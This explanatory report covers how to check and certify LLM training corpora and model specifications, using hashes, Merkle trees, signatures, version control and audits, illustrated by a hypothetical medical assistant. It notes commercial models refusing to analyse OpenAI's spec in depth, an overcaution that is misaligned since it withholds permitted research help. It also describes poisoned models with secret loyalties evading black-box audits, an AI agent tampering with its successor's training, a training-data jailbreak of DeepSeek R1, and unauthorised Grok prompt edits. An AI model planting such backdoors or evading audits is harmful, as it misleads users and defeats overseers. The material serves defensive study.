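# Checking training datasets and model specifications before they are certified

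## What is being certified, and what can go wrong with it

Much of what a large language model does can be traced to its training corpus and its model specification, both of which people can read. The training corpus is the collection of records on which a developer trains the model. The model specification, or model spec, is a document that describes how the developer intends the model to behave; some developers call theirs a constitution. Certification is a formal decision, by the developer or an outside body, that one of these items meets stated requirements.

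People use "certified" for several different acts. A manager who signs off a dataset before a training run has certified it, in a sense. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in several countries, urges data buyers to ask for something more formal: a certificate from the supplier that its systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier who has never looked for any can sign it honestly. Under SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for protecting software on its way from author to user, a customer can require a vendor to have a third-party auditor certify its practices. The most formal kind is a legal certificate, which a statute requires or recognises. Anyone who hears that a dataset is "certified" still has to ask who certified it, against which requirements, and after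 examining what.

A hypothetical company is building a medical-advice assistant. It plans to fine-tune a general-purpose model it already has, which means training the model further on narrower material. That material is 1,000,000 records, each pairing a patient's question with a good answer. The company bought some of the records from a supplier, collected some from public health websites and had its own clinicians write the rest. It also has a written specification, with clauses on matters such as when the assistant must send a user to an emergency department. It submits the records and the specification for certification before training starts.

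### How a fault ends up in the weights

A model is a collection of weights, numbers that determine how much each feature of the input influences the output. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) describe training as a loop in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper. The training program takes an example, measures the distance between the model's prediction and the target answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. If the target answer gives a child ten times the right dose of a drug, the program still adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to that dose.

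After training, nobody can find the poisoning by inspecting the model. An engineer can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does, but Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a model has too many weights for any human to analyse them and predict what it may do. Testers can only try inputs and observe the results, and they can only ever try a small fraction of the possible inputs.

A specification affects the weights less directly than training records do. Staff turn its clauses into example answers, instructions for the people who rate the model's output, and tests. OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*) and has since described the document as its shared framework for "training, evaluation, and governance". Using the same document for training and evaluation makes a bad clause worse than a bad record, because good records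 may outweigh a wrong one but nothing later in the process corrects the clause. Suppose the assistant's specification wrongly tells it to recommend emergency care for chest pain only after the pain has lasted an hour. Writers then produce thousands of answers that follow the clause, and testers who grade the model against the same document mark the behaviour as correct.

A correct specification does not guarantee a correct model, so certifying the specification does not certify the model's behavior. When OpenAI measured how consistently its models follow the Model Spec, the rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

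In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a fault in models and tried to detect it by testing the finished models without checking what went into them. They fine-tuned open models of three sizes on about 60,000 synthetic conversations, so that the models would encourage a user towards political violence or sabotage when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants. The planted behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it.

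Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models as an outside auditor would, using five techniques such as asking directly or writing the opening of the model's answer for it. All five found nothing when the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what sort of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. Reading the training data worked better. A commercial language model, asked to score 100 randomly drawn conversations by how concerning they were, picked out poisoned ones even when these made up only about 3% of the mix, though less precisely.

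This is a good reason to inspect the data, but it only weakly supports relying on spot checks. Three per cent of the assistant's corpus would be 30,000 records, and a random sample of 100 would contain about three of them. But a few hundred poisoned records can be enough, and if an attacker planted 250, the same sample would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of containing any. The poisoned conversations in the experiment were also alarming to read, and a careful attacker could write ones that are not.

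An auditor also cannot confirm which data produced a model's weights by repeating the training. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, note that the same code and data can yield different weights on each run, aside from the cost of a second run. So even a clean published corpus does not prove that the developer trained the model on it.

### Tampering and content error

Tampering and content errors need to be distinguished because the checks for one are nearly useless against the other. Tampering is an unauthorised change to a corpus or a specification. A content error is a defect in an item that nobody altered without authority, such as a wrong label, a false statement, forbidden material, or a contradiction between two clauses.

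Chaudhuri and colleagues use a well-known software example of each. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of a network product, which gave them a way into thousands of companies and the US government. The customers received something other than what the vendor meant to ship. Log4Shell was a flaw in a widely used logging package. Users had exactly the package its developers had released, but a feature the developers had added for innocent reasons let outsiders run code on users' machines.

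A tired clinician preparing a file for the assistant might enter 8 grams as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult, when the usual limit is 4. If everyone with authority approves the file and nobody changes it afterwards, comparing it with the file on the training machine shows no difference. Only a person who knows something about paracetamol, or a program with that information, will catch the error. Someone without authority might also edit the assistant's specification, changing "must tell the user to call an ambulance" to "should consider suggesting medical care". A reviewer who had never seen the original might well pass the new sentence, because it is grammatical and sounds prudent. Comparing the text with the authorised version reveals the edit, and whoever makes the comparison needs no medical knowledge.

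Data poisoning, which means putting records into a corpus in order to change how the trained model behaves, may or may not involve tampering. An employee who slips poisoned records into an approved file has tampered with it. But if a stranger posts false advice on a public health forum, and the company's own software collects the page as intended, nobody has altered the corpus without authority. The page will pass every check for tampering, and it may also pass a routine check of its contents because the stranger wanted it to look ordinary. Certifiers therefore have to search for deliberate poisoning separately.

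The SLSA guidelines for software make the same distinction. They define integrity as protection against tampering or unauthorised modification at any stage, and explicitly exclude code quality. A content review is also out of date as soon as the file changes, which happens easily with datasets. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, people clean, copy and extend them, often without giving the result a new version number.

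### What a hash, a signature and an attestation establish

Three tools recur in all of this work, and people regularly credit them with more than they deliver.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. If the hash of the file on the training machine matches the one the company recorded at approval, the file is identical to the one approved. A file approved with the paracetamol error would still pass, because the check doesn't test whether the contents are correct. Someone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can defeat the check, so the recorded hash needs protection.

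A digital signature links the hash to the approver's private key, a secret number that only the approver should hold. The approver uses this key to compute a value from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that value. NIST, the US standards institute, lists three services of a signature in its glossary entry *digital signature*: showing where the data came from, showing that it is unaltered, and preventing the signer from later denying the signature. Elsewhere, NIST defines the origin more strictly as whichever entity is "in possession of the private key". If a thief copies the chief medical officer's key, the thief's signatures verify as well as hers. Even when she signs the file herself, the signature shows that she approved those bytes but not whether she read them.

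An attestation is a signed claim about an item, which it identifies by its hash. The company might attest that two pharmacists reviewed 5,000 of the records and corrected every error they found. A reader can then verify that the company made this claim about this exact file, and can hold the company to it. The cryptography does not show whether the pharmacists did the work, so that requires other evidence. The NSA guidance similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed metadata recording a media file's origin and edits, are not enough on their own to determine whether the content is true.

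A corpus can have a matching hash, a valid signature and an honest attestation and still train an assistant to give people overdoses. These tools help keep a judgement about the corpus intact as it is passed on, but someone has to make that judgement first.

### Who might cause a fault

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give the fullest recent threat model for this subject in *AI Integrity*, written for a US policy institute. They divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a steady political slant, which they think testers can find fairly easily, through backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger), to a model that secretly schemes for the attacker without any trigger.

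Banerjee and Aarne name four possible attackers. They consider nation-states the most likely, and insiders and terrorist organisations moderately likely. The fourth is a misaligned AI agent, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, which might tamper with the training of its successor. These rankings are judgements, not measurements. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals seeking money because ransomware and theft pay better, which seems fair for the general-purpose models they have in mind. It fits the medical assistant less well, because a company selling a drug has an obvious reason to want the assistant to recommend it.

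For someone deciding what to check, an attacker's motive matters less than the attacker's access.

**Outsiders** can tamper with any data a developer collects from the public. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training, and could then get past that model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering. Fine-tuning data is mostly private and harder to tamper with, but if a developer trains on users' ratings, an outsider can get the model to produce bad answers and give them a thumbs-up.

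**Suppliers** are one step closer to the dataset. The NSA guidance warns that third-party data may be inaccurate "either unintentionally or through malicious intent". The buyer often cannot tell which, because a file that a hired labeller mislabelled on purpose can look the same as one produced by a labelling program with a bug.

**Insiders** can read the data filters and write records that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that fine-tuning data also gets less vetting than web data, because companies expect attacks from the internet more than from colleagues, but they give no figures. An AI agent with permission to edit training files is also an insider, whatever its motives. The software incidents listed under SLSA include the SushiSwap case, in which a contractor with access to the code redirected cryptocurrency to themselves. Review by a second person could have caught the change.

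**The developer itself** is a difficult case because senior executives, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, can often override security controls and influence the review of their own actions. If the head of the company orders a secret change, it may count as authorised. It would then not be tampering in the strict sense, and comparison with the authorised text would never reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne avoid this gap by defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized" modifications. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, contrasts secret changes with a bias that a developer writes openly into a published specification, which people can at least criticise. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

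**Plain mistakes** happen without an attacker, and they will probably account for most of the faults in the assistant's million records. The NSA document's examples include a data feed whose units change from miles to kilometres, and a change from milligrams to micrograms would do more harm.

Several of these people can also replace a legitimate component instead of editing it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about attackers who swap a model's weights for a poisoned set, swap the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives), or swap the filter that removes bad data. A filter swap is especially hard to notice. If an insider at the medical company replaces the dose filter with a weaker version, the company's own process still produces the corpus, so the company will hash and sign it in good faith. Banerjee and Aarne propose that two or more people approve any change to a filter,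 and that staff plant known-bad records to check that the filter still catches them. Aguirre and Millet describe a swap that a developer can make at the very end, in which a provider has one model audited and then puts another into service without users being able to tell.

| Source of the fault | What it might do to the assistant | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Posts false advice where the company collects pages | Tracing sources; searching for poisoning |
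| Supplier | Delivers mislabelled or doctored records | Tracing sources; checking contents; searching for poisoning |
| Insider, or an AI agent with access | Edits a clause after review; plants records; swaps a filter | Fixing the files and the filters; searching for poisoning; signatures from more than one person |
| Developer | Trains on other data than it submitted; serves another model | Proof that the certified inputs produced the model; outside audit |
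| Mistake | Gives a wrong dose, or contradicts itself between clauses | Checking the specification; checking contents |

### The steps in order

The order matters because every finding is a finding about particular bytes, so a change to the files after a check leaves that check describing something that no longer exists. For the assistant, the work runs as follows:

1. Fix the exact files: record a hash for the specification and for every record, so that all later work refers to the same text.
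2. Check the specification for contradictions, gaps and unsafe clauses, since the company will judge the records against it.
3. Trace each group of records to its source.
4. Check the contents of the records against written requirements, including the specification.
5. Search for poisoning that someone designed to survive step 4.
6. Sign the result, with attestations that state what the reviewers did.
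7. Prove that the signed inputs, and no others, produced the model. Aguirre and Millet built a working demonstration of this in 2024, for fine-tuning only.
8. Give an outside auditor enough access to test the company's claims.

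## Fixing the exact files before checking them

Suppose two pharmacists finish reviewing the medical assistant's records on a Friday. Over the weekend, an engineer slightly loosens a setting in the script that removes duplicate questions and reruns it, which adds back 9,000 records that the script used to drop. On Monday the company trains on the new file, including the 9,000 records nobody has reviewed, even though nobody acted in bad faith. To avoid this, the company has to freeze the corpus and the specification before the checking starts, and make every later change visible.

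### What goes into the manifest

The first step is to make a manifest, a list of every file or record with its hash. Some research groups already publish manifests with their data. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of 19 days missing from a news database, includes a manifest, a file of SHA-256 checksums, and a record-level provenance table. For *Public Battery Field Data* (2026), researchers downloaded 37 datasets and hashed all 7,209 files. Publishers supplied checksums for 5,935 of them, and all of these matched. The researchers recorded their own hashes for the rest, so later users can confirm that they have the same version, but not that the original download was correct. Other publishers don't provide hashes with their data. A user of Dolma, an open pre-training corpus, had to ask for them after downloading it (markusheimerl, in *Please provide a list of file hashes*).

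The manifest should cover more than the records. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written Russian, includes the code and the split between training and test data in its manifests. The assistant's manifest should also include the filters, the specification and every document the specification relies on. If a clause tells the assistant to follow "the current national formulary", the doses can change while the specification's hash stays the same. The company should copy a particular edition of the formulary into the frozen set.

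The company should hash the records in the form the training program reads, because hashes of the source files can miss duplicate records and don't fix what the model trains on. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined a dataset of pictures generated from Android apps. No two app files had the same hash, yet about 14% of the test pictures were identical to training pictures, because different app files can contain the same code. For *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 122 million documents from German academic websites, using a neural network to read the text out of PDFs. When they later ran the same process on byte-identical PDFs, it reproduced the stored text only 36% of the time.

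### Datasets that are only lists of web addresses

Many large datasets contain no files to hash. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that curators of image-and-caption datasets usually download and filter the images, then release only the web addresses and captions. Whoever controls an address can later put a different image there.

Domain registrations lapse, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain can serve new content from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the cost of exploiting this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and by the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000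 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the set) made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers also bought some of the domains, served only error messages, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

In response, publishers added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, and the most popular download tool, img2dataset, gained an option to check them. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper had no hashes. Even when hashes are published, people may not check them. Two older sets of face photographs had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each set, only one checked them.

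Strict checking also throws away a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images. Of those images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Re-encoding or resizing an image changes its hash. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates such edits, but attackers can craft images that fool it.

The problem is even worse for text. Idahl and colleagues publish addresses instead of the text of their corpus because European law on redistributing a curated corpus is unsettled. When they tried to download samples again in August 2026, they could still fetch 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs, but only 5% of the web page records and 8% of the PDF records reproduced the stored text exactly. The record identifiers are hashes of the text, so a user can at least see when a page no longer matches.

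People who rebuild a dataset from web addresses may also replace missing items. The download program for *Theia* (2026), a project on images of disasters and accidents, replaced each dead link with another from the same list until it had 100,000 images. Two teams could follow this procedure and end up with different images.

The medical company should therefore keep its own copy of every public health page it uses and record the page's address and the date. If a supplier offers only a list of addresses, the company has no files to freeze until it saves the pages.

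A snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when it was taken, so timing also matters. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when Wikipedia's regular snapshot would copy a given article. Vandalism added just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot even if volunteers revert it minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as bans on the attacker's accounts. Holding the snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, and applying trusted editors' corrections, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

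### One hash for a million records

A million hashes of 32 bytes make a manifest of 32 megabytes. The company could hash that list to get one value for the whole corpus. Dropbox's *Content Hash* does this for single files by hashing each 4-megabyte block, joining the hashes and hashing the result. But anyone checking one record against that value needs the entire list. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs.

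For the assistant, a program joins the hashes of records 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for records 3 and 4, and so on. That turns 1,000,000 hashes into 500,000. Another round leaves 250,000. When a round leaves an odd number, the program adds a filler. After 20 rounds one hash remains, the Merkle root. (Two to the power of 20 is 1,048,576, the first power of two above a million.)

An auditor who has the root can check whether a certain paracetamol record belongs to the frozen corpus. The company sends the record and 20 hashes: the hash of the neighbouring record, the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree. The auditor hashes the record, joins the result with the first of the 20 and hashes again, repeats this with each remaining hash, and compares the final value with the root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the auditor sees no other record. A corpus of a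 billion records would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built such a tree for about 9,600 street recordings labelled by type of vehicle. The bottom-level hash for each recording is

SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the audio ‖ hash of the features),

where ‖ means joining end to end and the features are the processed version of the sound that the model reads. If someone changes one label from "truck" to "car", that hash changes, then the one above it, and so on up to the root. Dahme's training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if there is a mismatch. Anyone copying the formula should mark where each field ends. Otherwise identifier 12 with label 3 and identifier 1 with label 23 both join to 123.

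Dahme also relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, after which the model misclassified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The model was small, and the attack changed about a quarter of its roughly 182 truck training recordings. Forty-eight bad records among the assistant's million would have less effect, unless they concerned a drug that the corpus rarely mentions. The root reveals such changes only if someone makes them after the company computes it, so it doesn't detect wrong labels supplied by a compromised labelling vendor, one of the attackers Dahme lists.

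### Storing the files and changing them

The company now has to keep the frozen files from changing. *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of industrial image repair, kept its data files read-only during the analysis. This prevents accidental changes, but an administrator can switch the setting back. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which accepts new files but prevents old ones from being overwritten. They also recommend keeping copies in separate locations and re-hashing the files periodically.

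The company will still need to make corrections. When a pharmacist finds the 8-gram paracetamol error, she proposes a corrected record and a second authorised person approves it. The system then saves a new version of the corpus beside the old one, with its own root. Comparing the two manifests shows exactly which records differ. The reviewers can then re-examine those records, along with anything that depends on the whole corpus, such as the search for duplicates. The second approval adds little if that person approves a change to 40,000 records because a colleague seems reliable, without reading the list of changes.

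Filters change many records at once, so each run needs an entry in a transformation log that records the root before and after, the program's hash and settings, who ran it, and how many records went in and came out. Idahl and colleagues publish such counts. They started with 1.88 billion captures of web pages. Text extraction and a minimum length of 300 characters left 786 million, and removing exact duplicates left 111 million. If a filter suddenly keeps far more or far fewer records than last month, someone should find out why. If a step always gives the same output, anyone with the input can rerun it and compare roots. Idahl and colleagues' trouble with PDFs shows that this check can fail when a step uses a neural network, so the company should store that step's output as well as the recipe.

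Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these controls impose "productivity taxes", and that this keeps companies from adopting them. They give no figures for the lost productivity.

### Hashing again when training starts

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue that data should ideally be checked before every use, because insiders can alter files in storage. One of their examples is an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models.

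Hashing a fine-tuning set takes very little time. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash a model of 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate, the assistant's corpus, about 2 gigabytes if the records average 2,000 characters, would take six seconds. A 10-terabyte pre-training corpus would take more than eight hours, though several machines could share the work. Hashing can also conflict with how training systems handle data. Some systems now load data straight into the graphics processor (GPU) that does the training, bypassing the main processor, where hashing usually runs. Training programs also shuffle the records, which changes any hash that depends on their order.

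Sentry is a research prototype that does the hashing on the GPU, where thousands of small programs can each hash a block at the same time. It can build Merkle trees, but for datasets it uses a lattice hash, which gives the same result whatever order the records are in. Sentry turns each record into a 64-byte hash, treats the hash as 32 numbers, and adds each number to its own running total, keeping only the lowest 16 bits. The company can keep separate totals for each supplier, and can remove a record by subtracting its hash.

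Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. The whole loading process ran up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text than on a main processor, and they report that the time-critical parts of dataset checking ran up to 180 times faster. Sentry also moves image decoding and resizing to the GPU, so hashing accounts for only part of the 27-fold gain. With records loaded in batches of 32, checking took 41% of the loading time for images on the main processor and 13% with Sentry. For text, the share fell from 76% to 5%. Storing a hash and a source label for every record added 5% to 6.5% to the size of the data. The prototype runs only on Nvidia hardware, and the tests used far fewer records than a pre-training run would.

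The running total is complete only after the last record has been processed, so by the time a mismatch appears, the model has already trained on the altered data. Dahme's check comes before loading, but someone could still swap the file between the check and the load. A careful company would do both checks and discard the run if the final total were wrong.

### Choosing where to keep the files and the root

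The company could keep everything in ordinary cloud object storage and hold the root somewhere else. It could pay for write-once storage. It could also publish the root in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but cannot alter unnoticed.

| Option | Main cost | Whom it stops or exposes | Who can still get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object storage, root kept elsewhere | Seconds or hours of hashing | Exposes an outsider or insider who can edit the files but not the root | Anyone who can replace both |
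| Write-once storage | Space for every old version; no quick deletion | Stops an insider or AI agent from overwriting approved files | Someone who points the training program at a different file |
| Root in a public log | 32 bytes per version, plus someone to compare | Exposes a developer who later presents a different corpus as the approved one | A developer who logs one corpus and trains on another |

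Fifty versions of the assistant's 2-gigabyte corpus would fit on a laptop. Extra copies of a pre-training corpus are expensive to store, so it makes more sense to store the base once and then only the changes. If a record turns out to contain a real patient's details, write-once storage may prevent the company from deleting it, so the company should search for personal data before it freezes any files.

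The public log needs the fewest resources of the three and is the only one that constrains the developer's management. Carlini and colleagues proposed one for web datasets, so that a compromised publisher could not secretly give different customers different lists. The log needs an operator that the developer doesn't control. Dahme counts git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, among the possible logs, but the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a fixed snapshot held by an outside archive instead of a link to the working copy for a similar reason. The medical company could lodge its root with an outside archive as soon as the files are frozen, before the reviewers begin.

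## Checking the model specification

Once its files are frozen, the medical company should read the specification before the records, because reviewers will judge the records against it. Suppose a clause wrongly allows the assistant to suggest aspirin for a child with a fever, even though aspirin can cause a rare and dangerous illness in such a child. A reviewer who follows the clause will pass every record that suggests aspirin and may send back the ones that warn against it, so careful reviewing will make the corpus worse.

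The error can spread well beyond the reviewers. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of documents that each define one category of harmful conversation. The one on harassment is more than 300 lines long. Each document is the source for the labelling guidelines, the prompts for an automatic classifier, the customer documentation and the test suites, so a wrong definition would affect all four.

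### Establishing that the text is the authorised one

Several texts decide how an assistant behaves, and an edit to any of them can have the same effect as an edit to the specification. The medical company should record a hash for each of these:

- the specification itself, with its definitions, its examples and any labels that rank one clause above another
- internal additions, such as a memo telling the record writers how to handle questions about pregnancy
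- the grading rubrics, which people or models use to score the assistant's answers
- the system prompt

Rubrics are easy to forget. If the specification requires the assistant to tell a user with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance, but the rubric gives full marks to any answer that "mentions medical help", training will push the model towards the rubric.

The system prompt overlaps with the specification but has a different purpose. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research group GovAI, Chan notes that system prompts usually include operational details, such as which tools the model can use. Specifications are usually meant for human readers, and the model may never see them while it answers. A change to the specification therefore reaches users only after more training, while a change to the system prompt can reach all of them within minutes.

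Each text also needs a version history that records the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, who proposed it and who approved it. This is ordinary practice in software, and OpenAI already publishes dated versions of its Model Spec with a log of changes. A standard tool can compare two versions line by line and show the text removed and added. The approver should be a named person with the relevant expertise, such as a clinician for a clause about chest pain, and should read that comparison rather than a colleague's summary of it.

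A line-by-line comparison shows where the text changed but not what else the change affects. If someone changes the definition of "emergency" from a condition that threatens life to one that immediately threatens life, the comparison shows one extra word, but the meaning of every clause that uses the term has changed. OpenAI gives each section of its Model Spec an authority level, and changing one label could let users override a rule that they previously could not. The approver therefore has to look up everything that depends on the changed line. She should also refuse any edit that changes both layout and content, because reflowing paragraphs can make the tool mark the whole document as changed, which makes a change to the content easy to miss.

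It also helps to store the specification's hash with every batch of training records. If the clinicians correct the aspirin clause in March, the company can find and reread all the records that people wrote or reviewed under the February text.

### The changes to Grok's system prompt

The best-documented unauthorised changes to a text of this kind happened in 2025, to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In February, Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. According to Newsday (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it.

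On 14 May, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. xAI said that an employee's "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but xAI said it "was circumvented in this incident", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

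xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that it planned a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed an update to other code rather than an employee. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said the update had accidentally brought a set of old instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours. Chan nevertheless counts this as an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and points out that xAI's risk framework of 20 August 2025 still described no measures to prevent such changes.

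All of these explanations come from xAI, and nobody outside the company can tell whether an employee really acted alone or management approved a change and then disowned it. Even so, the May and July cases point to a fairly simple control. Because staff may be able to bypass a review process, the server should also refuse to run any prompt whose hash is not on the approved list. In July the old instructions came in through code, and a check on the prompt file alone could have missed them, so the server should hash the fully assembled text that the model receives.

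Publishing the prompts wasn't enough either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that xAI had blamed the July incident on a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, but that line appeared nowhere in the public history of its prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

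The prompt is also only one way to change a chatbot's behaviour. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or some other control on the server could explain this.

### Published specifications and the ones developers use

Most developers do not publish even the system prompt. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published theirs. Anthropic has published the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes, but these prompts do not apply to its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. They also leave out the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

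OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, but *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows which version OpenAI used to train a particular model. The document and the models change on separate schedules. If a model breaks a clause, an outsider can't tell whether training failed or OpenAI added the clause after training.

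Chan proposes that developers publish much more about how closely their models follow their specifications. The report on a new model would give a test result for every behaviour in the specification or explain why there is none. Developers would keep measuring adherence after release and maintain a public list of serious violations. They would also describe their internal processes, such as who is responsible for adherence, how the specification shapes the training data, and whether staff may report egregious violations to outsiders.

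One process on Chan's list applies directly to the Grok incidents: a server's hardware could sign a statement of which system prompt it had loaded, and outsiders could compare that with the published prompt. This relies on secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can report which code they ran. Chan suggests it as something a developer might commit to in future and warns that it could slow the service down. It would have exposed the gap that Willison found, but it would not have explained Grok's changed answers in April or revealed anything about the specification behind the training.

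Chan acknowledges other weaknesses. Outsiders may be unable to verify that a company follows the processes it describes. A developer who builds in a secret loyalty will not mention it in the specification, so perfect adherence to the published text does not rule one out. It is hard to know what a score of 95% means, or whether 98% is meaningfully better. And if companies have to publish scores, they may make clauses vague or drop the difficult ones. The medical company could raise its score simply by replacing "must tell the user to call an ambulance" with "should respond appropriately to emergencies".

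Chan's list also omits a simple way to identify which version of the specification was used to train a model. A developer could publish that version's hash with each model, which would take almost no effort. Outsiders would have to trust that the hash is the right one until someone could prove it, but the developer could no longer change its claim about which version it used without others noticing.

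### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European regulators can already see more than the public can. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the European Commission says that providers can rely on its safety and security chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model it covers. Under Measure 7.1, whose wording the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the report must contain a specification of how the company intends the model to operate, including:

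- the principles that the model should follow
- how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt

None of these items covers which version of the specification the company used in training. The measure also does not specify how detailed the principles must be, or which system prompt the company must hand over when one model runs in several products. Chan (2026) answers these last two questions in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* by considering the purpose of the report, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate. On this reading, a principle needs every detail that could significantly affect a serious risk. For example, a ban on helping people build biological weapons should state whether the model may still give general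 facts about them. The company should also submit the prompts for all its own products, because they can differ in ways that matter. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt tells the model to take a non-partisan view when a user tries to force a partisan answer, but the prompt for outside developers does not.

Chan also suggests ways to catch an incomplete submission. If a company advertises that its model can work alone for hours, the company presumably has intentions about the model's autonomy, and the specification should contain them. If outsiders have extracted a product's system prompt and it looks quite different from the submitted one, the AI Office should ask why. These are one researcher's interpretations and do not bind the AI Office.

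The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits the chapter to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The medical company only fine-tunes someone else's model on a million records, so the chapter probably doesn't apply to it, but the list in Measure 7.1 is still reasonable to copy.

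### Searching the text for contradictions

Even a specification that exactly matches the text the company approved can contain instructions that writers cannot follow. Two clauses may each be sensible and conflict only when both apply to the same request. Reading the document from start to finish is a poor way to find such pairs, because the two clauses may be fifty pages apart.

Xie and colleagues built a tool called VeriSpec to look for them and tried it on the version of OpenAI's Model Spec dated 18 August 2026. Commercial language models often refused to analyse the document in depth because it mentioned OpenAI and its models, so the researchers first replaced those names with invented ones and checked that nothing else had changed.

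The researchers next looked for every principle. OpenAI had marked 279 of them with short codes, and the researchers added 126 more with the help of an AI coding agent, for a total of 405. They counted a sentence only if it prescribed some behaviour. They would count "the assistant may refuse", which grants a permission, but not "the assistant may encounter errors", which describes a possibility.

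VeriSpec then rewrites each principle as a rule with four parts:

- the code that links it to the original sentence
- its authority level
- a precondition, the situation in which the rule applies
- a postcondition, what the assistant must do in that situation

The preconditions and postconditions stay in plain English. Each rule also keeps its context, meaning the examples, definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the document that help interpret it.

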